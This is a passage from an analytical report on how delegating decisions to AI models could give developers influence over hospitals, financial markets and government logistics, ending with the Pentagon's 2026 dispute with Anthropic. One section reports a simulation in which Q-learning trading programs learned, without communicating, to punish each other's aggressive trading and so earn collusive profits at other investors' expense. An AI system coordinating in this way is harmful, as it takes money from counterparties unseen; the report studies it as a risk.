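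Developers are trying to reach hospitals more directly. In September 2026, OpenAI let hospitals connect their Epic records to ChatGPT for Healthcare, so clinicians can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) lists seven launch partners, including the large hospital chain HCA Healthcare. According to State of AI, ChatGPT can read the record but can't write to it, so it can't place an order. It can still leave a fact out of a summary, and OpenAI controls both the model and the standing instructions in this product.

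Epic's AI agents can now look up information and carry out tasks in other companies' software, according to *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026).

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model, one of Epic's older predictive models, spread to hundreds of hospitals before outsiders had tested it properly. It scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so that staff can treat it early. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) checked the model's scores against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

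Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18% of the total) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). About one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. The model scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who didn't 63% of the time, whereas Epic's own documents had reported 76% to 83%.

Epic released a revised version of its sepsis model in 2022, with a more standard definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Local testing is still patchy. Everson and colleagues asked hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 whether they tested most of their models for accuracy, tested them for bias and monitored them after installation. About 47% did all three and 33% did none.

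Nobody gained from the missed cases, and there is no sign that Epic wanted the model to favour any group of patients, so this was not steering. But a deliberate change to the model would have reached the same hospitals, and many had no procedure that would have caught it.

### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care doctors answered 18 patient messages using AI drafts, four of which contained errors (PcMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). For each faulty draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct the error adequately, and 35% to 45% sent the draft unedited (epocrates). All but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error (Medical Economics). The doctors may have been less careful because no real patients were waiting for answers.

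Training does not seem to solve the problem. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult GPT-4o's suggestions, and about 70% did. Those randomly assigned suggestions with serious errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those assigned correct ones.

Warnings help somewhat. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians received ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, with deliberate errors in the advice on three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Such a light might work better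 against steering by one developer than against mistakes that rival models share.

Experience also helps doctors resist wrong suggestions, though not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists got 82.3% right when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

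In all of these experiments, researchers showed doctors the advice and asked them to do a task, but in ordinary work doctors often ignore such advice. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 clinicians at a New York health system and found that they used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients. After the system improved its prompts, use rose from 12% to 20%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in live pilots, and clinicians had to edit nearly every draft they did use. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that AI drafts in a Dartmouth study of 146,000 messages were often too long and skipped follow-up questions.

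A trial in real clinics also found no sign that doctors copied the AI. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some patients could use a chatbot before they saw a specialist. The researchers then tried to tell from the doctors' notes which patients had used it, and did little better than chance. That is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the test could easily have missed a shift of two percentage points in one kind of decision.

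These results allow a rough estimate of delegation, the *d* in the earlier measure of steering. If clinicians use 19.4% of drafts and fail to fix about 70% of the errors in them:

d ≈ 0.194 × 0.70 ≈ 0.14

This figure combines real use in one city with a simulation in another, so it is only a guide. It is still far below the 80% in the invented referral example, which suggests that drafted messages would have been a fairly weak way for a developer to steer patients. However, doctors would leave in a slant more often than an error, because they would find nothing wrong to fix.

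Doctors probably delegate more now. The New York logs end in August 2024, and models have improved a lot since then. Epic is also trying to reduce the number of edits doctors need to make to each note. As drafts get better, doctors find fewer problems when they check them, so checking feels less worthwhile. Doctors may also lose practice, which is the worry behind the Polish colonoscopy study.

In Anthropic's *Q&A with Seth Hain, SVP of R&D at Epic*, Hain says that clinicians who send every AI draft unedited, or who never use one, are using the tool incorrectly, and that hospitals have to monitor for both. Alerts that never appear are harder to monitor, because the clinician has nothing to accept or edit.

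### Prescriptions without a doctor's visit

Utah has gone further and let an AI make the decision. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI can write a patient's first acne prescription without a visit to a doctor. The AI must choose from a short list of treatments applied to the skin (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

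A physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, the physician reviews prescriptions after the AI has issued them, and after that reviews only a weekly sample. The AI therefore only makes recommendations at first, and becomes an agent at patient 101.

Acne creams are a sensible place to start, because a poor choice rarely does lasting harm. The staged review should catch an AI that prescribes something unsafe, but it would be much less likely to catch one that slightly preferred one manufacturer's cream, since every prescription in the weekly sample would look reasonable. Another company's AI already renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines in Utah, so the state seems willing to extend the approach if the results are good.

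### A cheaper pill at the top of the list

Suppose a summary tool ends each summary with treatments to consider. For patients whose diabetes is getting worse, it first lists a newer pill that costs $210 a month and also protects the kidneys, then an older one that costs $10. After an update, it lists the older pill first.

Suppose hospitals using the tool see 5,000 such patients each working day, doctors read the summary for 60% of them, and the new order changes the prescription for 3% of those patients. These figures are invented, though a 3-point change is smaller than the effect of listing sponsored books first in the chatbot shopping experiment.

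patients switched per day = 5,000 × 0.60 × 0.03 = 90

Over 250 working days, 22,500 patients would get the older pill instead. Once they had all switched, spending on their pills would be $54 million a year lower (22,500 × $2,400). Insurers and public programmes would save most of that, and patients who pay part of the price themselves would save some. The newer pill's maker would lose sales, and some patients with weak kidneys would lose protection they needed.

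The change might be legitimate. Many hospitals want doctors to try cheap drugs first, and if this hospital had asked for the new order, the hospital would be in control. The change would be steering if the developer or integrator had made it for its own reasons, perhaps because that company also sold services to insurers.

Existing checks would probably miss a software update that reordered the treatments suggested to clinicians and so reduced spending. The US Food and Drug Administration does not regulate much of the software that advises clinicians, provided they can review the basis for the advice themselves, so it might never review the change. Hospital ethics boards review research on patients, and a software update isn't research. Insurers' auditors look for unnecessary spending, so they might well notice an update that put an expensive pill first, but they would have no reason to investigate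 a fall in spending.

The newer pill's maker is the most likely to notice. Drug companies buy detailed prescription data, and this one would want to know why its sales had dropped at hospitals with a particular kind of software. That protection exists only when the loser is a large company. If the update had just made the tool less likely to suggest a follow-up appointment, no company would be tracking the change.

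A drug manufacturer has already paid to influence software that doctors use. Practice Fusion, which made record software for doctors' offices, took nearly $1 million from an opioid manufacturer and let the manufacturer help design an alert about treating pain. The alert ran from 2016 to 2019 and was meant to increase opioid prescriptions. In January 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to settle the US Justice Department's criminal and civil investigations. The company was an integrator and used no general-purpose model, which supports the view that hospitals should watch their software suppliers at least as closely as the developers. Prosecutors needed their legal powers to expose the arrangement, and by then thousands of doctors had seen the alert.

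### When Change Healthcare went down

A hospital can depend heavily on a supplier that makes no medical decisions. In February 2024, criminals broke into Change Healthcare, which passes bills and approval requests between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. Its owner, UnitedHealth, disconnected the systems to contain the attack, and some services stayed down for weeks.

The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals that March. It found that 94% had suffered financially and 74% reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in getting insurers' approval for treatment. Two-thirds said switching to another company was difficult. UnitedHealth lent billions of dollars to hospitals and doctors who could not get their bills paid.

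Most hospitals today could cope with losing an AI model more easily than with losing Change Healthcare. If a doctor's note-writing tool stopped and typing each note took five extra minutes, seeing 20 patients would add an hour and 40 minutes to the workday, which is unpleasant but possible. A model is also easier to replace than Change, which, like SWIFT, was useful only because of its connections to other organisations.

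The comparison becomes less reassuring as models take over the paperwork that Change handled, such as bills and approval requests. Epic is also working with UnitedHealthcare, Aetna and a smaller insurer on checks that tell staff whether a treatment needs approval, and four health systems use them so far. Those connections run on a standard data format and may not need a general-purpose model. But if a hospital's agents prepared every request and its billing staff had left, losing the model could stop payments within days, much as losing Change did in 2024. Some hospitals had no contract with Change and learned that they relied on it only when another supplier's service stopped working. A hospital could likewise rely unknowingly on a model that several of its suppliers use.

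## Financial markets

Banks and investment firms let software make decisions long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. A card company's software can block a payment before anyone has looked at it, and trading programs buy and sell shares faster than a person could read the order. Some parts of finance therefore delegate far more to software than hospitals do. However, most of this software is specialised, and the bank or fund often built it, so this delegation alone does not give the developers of general-purpose models much power.

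### Which models make the decisions

Between May and August 2025, European Central Bank (ECB) supervisors questioned 13 banks about their use of AI for fraud detection and credit scoring, which estimates how likely a borrower is to repay. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), none of the banks used generative AI for either task. They used older methods such as gradient boosting, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, and most had built the models themselves. The banks said generative AI would take too long to develop for credit scoring, cost too much and be too hard to trust. A change to OpenAI's models that summer would therefore not have affected these banks' credit scores.

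People made most credit decisions with a model's help, but banks often automated decisions on small consumer loans. At some banks, the "human in the loop" only explained the decision to customers who asked. The ECB reported the banks' answers without checking them. The workshops also took place more than a year ago, and at least one large European bank, BBVA, has gone further, with a credit-risk tool that an OpenAI engineer helped it build.

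General-purpose models are better suited to investment research, because much of the work is reading. An analyst might ask a model to compare ten years of a company's accounts or explain what has changed in a central bank's statement. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) cites the European markets regulator's finding that asset managers use AI, including language models, mainly to support human decisions. The few funds that advertise using AI to help manage their portfolios have performed no better or worse than similar funds.

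Software already makes most trading decisions. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) attributes 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other large markets to algorithms that use machine learning. That seems high for machine learning alone, because estimates of this size usually cover all algorithmic trading, including programs that follow fixed rules. Few of these programs are language models, which are too slow for the fastest trading. A language model can still influence a trade indirectly, for example by scoring a news story as good or bad for a company and passing the score to the trading program.

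These arrangements may be changing quickly. Eurofi's *Scaling AI in the EU financial sector* (2026) summarises a March 2026 seminar at which an industry speaker said AI was beginning to reshape core decisions, even among senior managers.

### What the authorities have found

Several public bodies have warned about AI in finance, but they have measured much less than they have warned about.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole British financial system, published an assessment of AI in April 2025. It drew on a 2024 survey in which 75% of financial firms said they used AI. General-purpose and similar models accounted for 17% of uses. Firms said 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

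Cecchetti and colleagues wrote their report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system. The four economists used their own judgement to rank 11 features of AI by how much each could add to the risk of a financial crisis. They put the difficulty of monitoring AI first, followed by the small number of suppliers and the similarity of their models.

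The Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks and regulators, proposed 12 practices for firms adopting AI in June 2026. The first four cover governance of the whole organisation, including the role of a firm's board, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026). The ECB returned to the subject in November with Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (2026), which used surveys and a new indicator of companies' exposure to AI. The paper's main warning, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), is that firms could share a risk through a common supplier even if they use AI for different tasks.

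| Authority | What it measured | What it only warned of |
|---|---|---|
| ECB supervisors, 2025 | Two uses of AI at 13 banks, as the banks described them | Growing reliance on outside suppliers |
| Bank of England committee, April 2025 | How many firms use AI, and how automated the uses are | Similar models leading firms to take similar positions |
| European Systemic Risk Board committee, December 2025 | Little that was new, since it mostly compiled other bodies' surveys | Hard-to-monitor AI, few suppliers, similar models |
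| Financial Stability Board, June 2026 | Mainly a list of practices for firms | Risks that firms should manage as they adopt AI |
| ECB paper, November 2026 | Adoption rates and companies' exposure to AI | Shared suppliers spreading trouble between firms |

None of these figures measures how many investment decisions depend on the same general-purpose model, which we would need to know to judge how far one developer's update could move a market.

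### How a shared model could move prices

Suppose 100 funds each hold $20 million of one company's bonds, and the company publishes an ambiguous profit figure. Each fund has a one-in-ten chance of selling. If their analysts decide independently, about ten funds will sell, for a total of about $200 million. The chance that more than 20 will sell is less than one in 1,000.

Now suppose every fund acts on the same model's analysis of the news. Nine times out of ten, no fund sells, but the tenth time, all 100 try to sell $2 billion of bonds at once and find few buyers. Average sales are the same in both cases.

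Similar trades can also build up over months. If a model keeps recommending the same bonds to many funds, their portfolios become similar, and when one fund has to sell, its sales push down the value of what the others hold. Something like this happened in August 2007 to funds that picked shares by computer. Many had arrived at similar strategies on their own, and they lost heavily within a few days when some of them began to sell.

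A market can also fail because traders all withdraw at once. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9% at their lowest point that afternoon, then recovered most of the loss within half an hour. US regulators found that one investment firm's program had been selling $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value follows share prices. When prices moved sharply, many automated traders paused, which left few buyers. Dealers who relied on the same hosted model to interpret news might all stop offering prices if that model failed.

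An AI developer that supplied many traders could make episodes like those of 2007 and 2010 more likely, but the traders in those episodes had no common AI supplier.

### A run on a simulated fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, tested whether AI investors would all rush to take their money out of a fund. Their simulated fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can leave early, and those who leave receive 1 for certain. To pay them, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 for every 1 it pays out, so each departure hurts the investors who stay. Someone who stays receives:

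payoff = 2 × s × (50 − 1.25 × W) ÷ (50 − W)

Here s is the strength of the fund's investments, from 0 to 1, and W is the number of investors who leave. At a strength of 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody leaves, 1.00 if 20 leave and 0.79 if 29 do. The best choice therefore depends on what the others do, as in a bank run. Below a strength of 0.5, each investor should leave whatever the others do, and above about 0.77, each should stay.

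The researchers compared two kinds of AI investor. Some used *Q-learning*, a simple form of trial and error in which a program keeps a running estimate of what each action earns and usually chooses the action with the higher estimate. These programs trained in 25 separate rounds of 500,000 episodes. The others were copies of R1, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They read the rules and chose without any training in the game.

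The Q-learning programs and the copies of R1 all left when the fund was very weak and stayed when it was strong. Between those extremes, the Q-learning programs all switched from leaving to staying at a strength of about 0.56. The copies of R1 made different choices, even though they had identical instructions and the researchers had set the model's randomness to zero. Some copies predicted that the rest would stay, while others planned for the worst case.

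The researchers then made the fund's return uncertain. A strength of 0.8 now meant an 80% chance of the full return and a 20% chance of nothing. The average payoff did not change, and the copies of R1 behaved almost as before. The Q-learning programs left at nearly every strength, even when staying was clearly better.

Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and never sits on a cold one again. At a strength of 0.8, staying pays 1.6 on average if nobody leaves. Each total loss cuts the program's estimate of that payoff by a tenth, so five in a row would take it from 1.6 to 0.94. The program then usually leaves for the certain payment of 1, so it rarely gets the results that would correct its estimate. A failed fund pays nothing to anyone who stayed, so many programs' estimates become too low at the same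 time.

Thirty copies of R1 did not all do the same thing, which weakens the simplest version of the worry about shared models. But they became more alike when the researchers gave each copy slightly different private information about the fund. All of them then reasoned that investors would leave if their own information fell below some cutoff. This setup is closer to real markets, where investors have different information, but the experiment covered only one language model making one choice. Anand and colleagues suggest automatic pauses in trading as one protection.

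### Trading programs that learn to hold back

Similar algorithms can also help traders at other investors' expense. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which two Q-learning programs are given an asset's true value. If both trade aggressively, the price soon reflects that information and their profits shrink. Both would earn more if both held back, but then either could earn still more by trading a little more than the other.

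Each experiment had 1,000 separate sessions, which continued until the programs in every session had kept the same strategies for a million periods. The researchers measured collusion as:

collusion = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

On a scale from 0 (full competition) to 1 (a perfect cartel), the programs scored about 0.75 in markets with little random trading. They earned about 10% more than they would have under full competition, which implies that a perfect cartel would have earned about 13% more than under full competition.

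Nobody had told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate. They had learned to react to the price. When it moved far enough from its usual level, as it would if one of them had traded too much, both traded aggressively for about two periods and then held back again. The threat of this punishment deterred each program from trading too much. When the researchers hid the previous price from the programs, the extra profit disappeared.

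In markets with a lot of random trading, the programs could not monitor each other this way, but they still earned more than competitors would. They had mistakenly learned from bad luck to avoid aggressive trades, much as Anand and colleagues' programs learned to leave the fund, but here the mistake increased both traders' profits.

Brown (2025) argues in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that this should not be called collusion, because collusion means a secret agreement and the researchers themselves say there was no agreement or intent. The distinction matters for deciding whether anyone broke the law, but the people on the other side of the trades lose money either way.

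All the programs used the same algorithm with the same settings, which Dou and colleagues say makes collusion easier but isn't essential. They suggest that traders who build on similar general-purpose models could end up in something like a "hub-and-spoke" cartel, in which competitors coordinate through a common supplier. The developer would be the hub, perhaps without knowing it. But the researchers tested small programs that learn from a table of past payoffs, so extending their results to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models is conjecture.

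### What influence would require

Nobody chooses the outcome in these simulations. Similarly, if 100 funds followed one developer's model, the developer could help cause a crash without wanting one, and might lose money in it too. It would have power over the market, in the sense used here, only if it could choose which way prices moved. It could profit without that power, but only if it knew before others did which way its model was about to push prices.

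A developer might find in testing that next Tuesday's update makes its model rate companies with large debts as riskier. It could then sell those companies' bonds on Monday and buy them back more cheaply on Wednesday, even though it had not slanted the model on purpose.

An AI developer's employee who traded ahead of a model update could be liable under American law on grounds similar to those used against R. Foster Winans. In the early 1980s, Winans helped write a *Wall Street Journal* column that often moved share prices, and he told a stockbroker what was coming before publication. A court convicted him, and in 1987 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions, partly because he had misused information that belonged to his employer. A case against the developer itself would be harder to make, because the information is its own and it may owe no duty of confidence to the people it trades with.

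European law covers more of this. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation bans trading on precise, non-public information that would probably have a significant effect on a price, regardless of who owns the information. A planned model update might qualify if its effect on particular bonds were clear enough, but that would be difficult to prove for a change that slightly lowers the model's assessments of thousands of companies.

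A developer could instead tilt its model towards certain issuers, the companies and governments that sell shares and bonds. A company that owes $10 billion would eventually save $10 million a year if the tilt lowered its interest rate by a tenth of a percentage point. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) notes that AI-related firms continue to take on more debt, so developers may be tempted to favour themselves or their partners. An analyst could easily ask a model to assess bonds issued by its own developer or by a major investor in that developer. No developer is known to have tilted a model this way.

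Other investors limit what such a tilt could achieve. If the tilt made a bond too expensive, a fund that did not use the model could sell the bond or bet against it, and would profit when the price fell. Hospitals have no equivalent, because nobody makes money by correcting a skewed list of referrals. This protection is strong for the shares of large companies, weak for bonds that rarely trade, and almost absent for small-business loans, which banks mostly keep.

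Deliberately biasing a model could count as market manipulation. The EU bans spreading misleading signals about a security if the person spreading them knew, or should have known, that the signals were misleading. In the United States, the main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, requires intent or recklessness. A developer could answer that a new training method had changed the model's output, as it could with a bank's loan recommendations. Cecchetti and colleagues want regulators to amend the rules on insider trading and market abuse to take account of AI.

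### Rating agencies and Aladdin

Financial institutions have twice before built the judgement of a few private companies into their routine work. Credit-rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and three of them (S&P, Moody's and Fitch) issue more than 90% of ratings. In 1936, American regulators barred banks from buying bonds classed as speculative in the rating manuals. From 1975, ratings from approved agencies also helped determine how much capital brokers had to hold. An investor who thought a rating was wrong might still have to act on it.

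Issuers usually pay for their own ratings, which gives rating agencies a reason to be generous. According to the official US inquiry into the financial crisis, Moody's gave its top grade to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them. The Justice Department accused S&P of delaying and weakening updates to its rating models to protect its business. In 2015, S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle that case and related state cases, without admitting that it had broken the law.

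In 2010 Congress told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. The same three rating companies still dominate, so the old rules can't have been the only source of their influence; many funds' own investment policies, for example, refer to ratings. No comparable rule requires a bank to follow a general-purpose model, but if a regulator began to treat one as the standard way to check a loan, its developer would gain some of the rating companies' old power. Critics could compare ratings with what borrowers later did because ratings are public, but a model's advice to a fund is private and so harder for outsiders to check.

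BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, built a system called Aladdin to measure the risks in its own portfolios, then began selling it to others, including competitors. In 2020, the *Financial Times* found that just a third of Aladdin's 240 clients had $21.6 trillion on the system. BlackRock can change the software, which many clients would take a long time to replace, and it trades in the same markets as they do. Its position resembles that of an AI developer that competes with its customers.

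There is no public evidence that BlackRock has used Aladdin to steer its clients' investments. Its contracts and internal barriers are meant to keep clients' information away from its own fund managers, and one proven breach could drive away competitors that trust it with data on their holdings. Clients also choose many of the assumptions and make the final decisions. Aladdin could still make a market less stable if its figures led many clients to cut the same risk at once.

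BlackRock's restraint in running Aladdin, its risk-analysis system, is encouraging, but Aladdin's output is easier to check than a language model's judgement. A fund can use Aladdin to estimate what it would lose if interest rates rose by one percentage point, run the same calculation on another system, and investigate any large difference. This check works less well for language models' views on a company's prospects, because two models can disagree without either having made a mistake.

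## Government supply and logistics

In armies and health services, *logistics* means forecasting what people will need, ordering it, moving it, deciding who gets it when there isn't enough, and keeping equipment in repair. Governments have used software for this work for decades and are now buying general-purpose models too, though a government can buy a model without letting it make decisions.

### Planning aids and systems that commit resources

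The same prediction can feed a planning aid, which gives information to an official, or a committing system, which spends money or moves goods unless somebody stops it.

| Task | As a planning aid | As a committing system |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand | Estimates how many fuel pumps the army will need | Raises the stock target itself |
| Ordering | Compares suppliers' quotes | Places the order |
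| Routing | Suggests a faster road | Dispatches the lorry |
| Allocating scarce stock | Ranks requests for an official to consider | Releases stock in ranked order |
| Maintenance | Warns that a part may fail | Grounds the aircraft and reserves the part |

People can also turn a planning figure into a commitment by relying on it. In December 2020, American states arranged Covid vaccinations around federal forecasts of how many doses they would get, then received fewer. General Gustave Perna, who ran the distribution, apologised.

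The US Defense Logistics Agency supplies the armed forces with most of their spare parts and nearly all of their fuel. Under its Master Solicitation for Automated Simplified Acquisitions, the standing rules for small purchases, software can request quotes, compare them and place many orders without a human buyer. This software follows fixed rules that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can change. In 2025 the agency said it was also using more than 50 AI models, for jobs such as forecasting demand and spotting risky suppliers. Specialised statistical models usually do this kind of work better than language models.

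General-purpose models are more useful for work with text, such as reading a supplier's contract or explaining why a forecast has changed. They would matter much more if an agency let an AI agent read the forecast and place the order.

### What governments have bought

In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to its whole workforce. It began with Google's Gemini and later added ChatGPT and Grok. By July 2026 it had almost 1.7 million users, according to Nextgov, a news site about government technology.

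One official told Vincent that they had instructed staff not to bring in any work they hadn't run through AI at least once. That order makes an optional tool a required step without any change to the software. Another official said they could do four hours' work in 20 minutes at home with Claude, but not on GenAI.mil, which couldn't access their inbox and didn't let them build agents. The department was already training sailors to build agents in July, so the limit on building agents may not last.

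The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, negotiates prices with developers under a programme called OneGov. In August 2025 it announced that agencies could have ChatGPT for $1 for a year and Gemini for 47 cents. Anthropic made a similar offer, and *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) reports that the $1-per-user price would last until 31 October 2026. Agencies can easily try several developers' models at these prices, but an agency may also build its routine around one of them before it learns what it will pay when the offer ends. A one-month extension gives it little time to plan.

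In England, the NHS Federated Data Platform combines hospital data, including data on waiting lists, operating theatres and discharges. Supply-chain management was one of the platform's five intended uses. NHS England awarded the contract in November 2023 to a group led by the American software company Palantir, for up to £330 million over seven years. NHS England says that hospitals control their own data and that Palantir may process it only on the NHS's instructions.

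The core of Palantir's NHS platform is data software, which a hospital can use to fill an empty operating slot without a general-purpose model. If the NHS adds such a model, Palantir will integrate it, as it already does for the Pentagon's Maven system, which sorts and analyses intelligence. Palantir would then be able to replace the developer's model while keeping its own software in place, much as Epic can in American hospitals.

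There is little evidence that governments delegate logistics decisions to general-purpose models. The systems known to commit resources mostly follow fixed rules, and officials mostly use general-purpose models to read and write.

### A model that ranks requests for medicine

Even a planning aid can decide who goes without, if officials always follow it. Suppose a health ministry has 10,000 vials of an antibiotic to distribute this week. Four regions have each asked for 4,000. A model gives each region marks out of 100 for how ill its patients are (severity), how soon it will run out (urgency), and how much of its past deliveries it used before they expired (record). It then combines them:

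score = 0.5 × severity + 0.3 × urgency + 0.2 × record

The ministry fills requests in order of score until the stock is gone. After an update, the model gives severity a weight of 0.4 and record a weight of 0.3 (all figures are invented).

| Region | Severity | Urgency | Record | Old score | Old delivery | New score | New delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 85 | 75 | 60 | 77 | 4,000 | 74.5 | 4,000 |
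| Hills | 80 | 70 | 40 | 69 | 4,000 | 65 | 0 |
| City | 60 | 60 | 95 | 67 | 2,000 | 70.5 | 4,000 |
| Plains | 55 | 65 | 80 | 63 | 0 | 65.5 | 2,000 |

Hills has the second most serious need, but its small hospitals often let medicine expire, so moving 0.1 of the weight takes it from a full delivery to nothing. Moving 0.03 would have put City ahead of Hills and cut Hills's delivery in half.

The change in the model has such a large effect because of the ministry's allocation rule. If the ministry instead divided the vials in proportion to the scores, Hills would get 2,500 before the update and about 2,360 after it. A ministry can therefore limit a developer's influence over deliveries through its choice of allocation rule, without inspecting the model.

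Hardly anyone would notice what had happened. The ministry still ships 10,000 vials, so the national total looks normal. City and Plains have no reason to complain. The pharmacist in Hills sees an empty shelf during a national shortage and may assume that every region is short. Only the ministry's stock office sees all four deliveries, and to spot the change it would have to compare this week's ranking with what the old model would have produced.

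If the ministry used a language model to read the regions' written requests, there might be no list of weights to compare. A new version might happen to favour well-documented requests more than the old one did. The ministry could also have asked for the change to reduce waste, or the integrator could have rewritten the prompt. People in Hills would not be able to tell which of the three had happened.

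To appeal, Hills would have to show that it would have ranked higher before the update. It would need the marks for all four regions, the model's version, instructions and ranking, and the name of whoever approved the result. If the ministry kept only the final delivery list, nobody could rerun the decision. The developer might also have retired the old version. Even with complete records, an appeal that succeeded a month later would come after patients in City and Plains had used the vials.

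In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California used a formula, much simpler than an AI model, to help choose which staff would get the first 5,000 doses of Covid vaccine. It picked only seven of more than 1,300 resident doctors. The formula gave points for age and for working in particular units, but residents are mostly young and rotate between units. The residents protested, and the hospital apologised and changed the plan. They had found out quickly because they work in the same buildings as the colleagues who were getting the vaccine. Regions waiting for supplies on separate lorries would not find out so quickly that others had been favoured.

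### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. In 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with Claude's developer, Anthropic. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. The department did not object at first, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner*, filed in court in April 2026.

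In September 2025, while negotiating over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to relax other limits but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where an error could kill soldiers or civilians, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI can do with enormous amounts of data about people. The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore about who should decide how Claude may be used.

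On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept his department's terms. If it refused, the department would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or commandeer Claude under the Defense Production Act. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable.

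Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that the department makes military decisions and may choose its contractors, but that Anthropic could not in good conscience agree. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He also required the company to keep serving the military for up to six months.

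OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the department had accepted principles that opposed domestic mass surveillance and supported human responsibility for the use of force. If so, the department could tolerate similar limits when they referred to existing law and left the final say to the department.

The formal determination is dated 3 March. Anthropic received notice on 4 March, the same day Under Secretary Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, emailed Amodei: "I think we are very close here".

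### How long replacement took

On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a deadline it missed by about a month. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved, and that Maven had switched to other models months before.

Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that the change had not disrupted operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Michael said that soldiers much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok far faster. Michael had pushed for the change and Sankar sells the system, so both have reason to make the change sound easy. Still, it is plausible that Maven moved early, because Palantir could do most of the work in one place. Michael also admitted that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single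 model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic.

### The case in court

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. The American law firm Jones Walker explains that one law covers only the military's supply chain, while the other applies across federal purchasing, and challenges under it go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco heard the first case. In March she temporarily blocked the military label and the wider orders, and the government let its employees and contractors continue using Claude (PBS, *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*). On 27 August she ruled that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and she blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s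 blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

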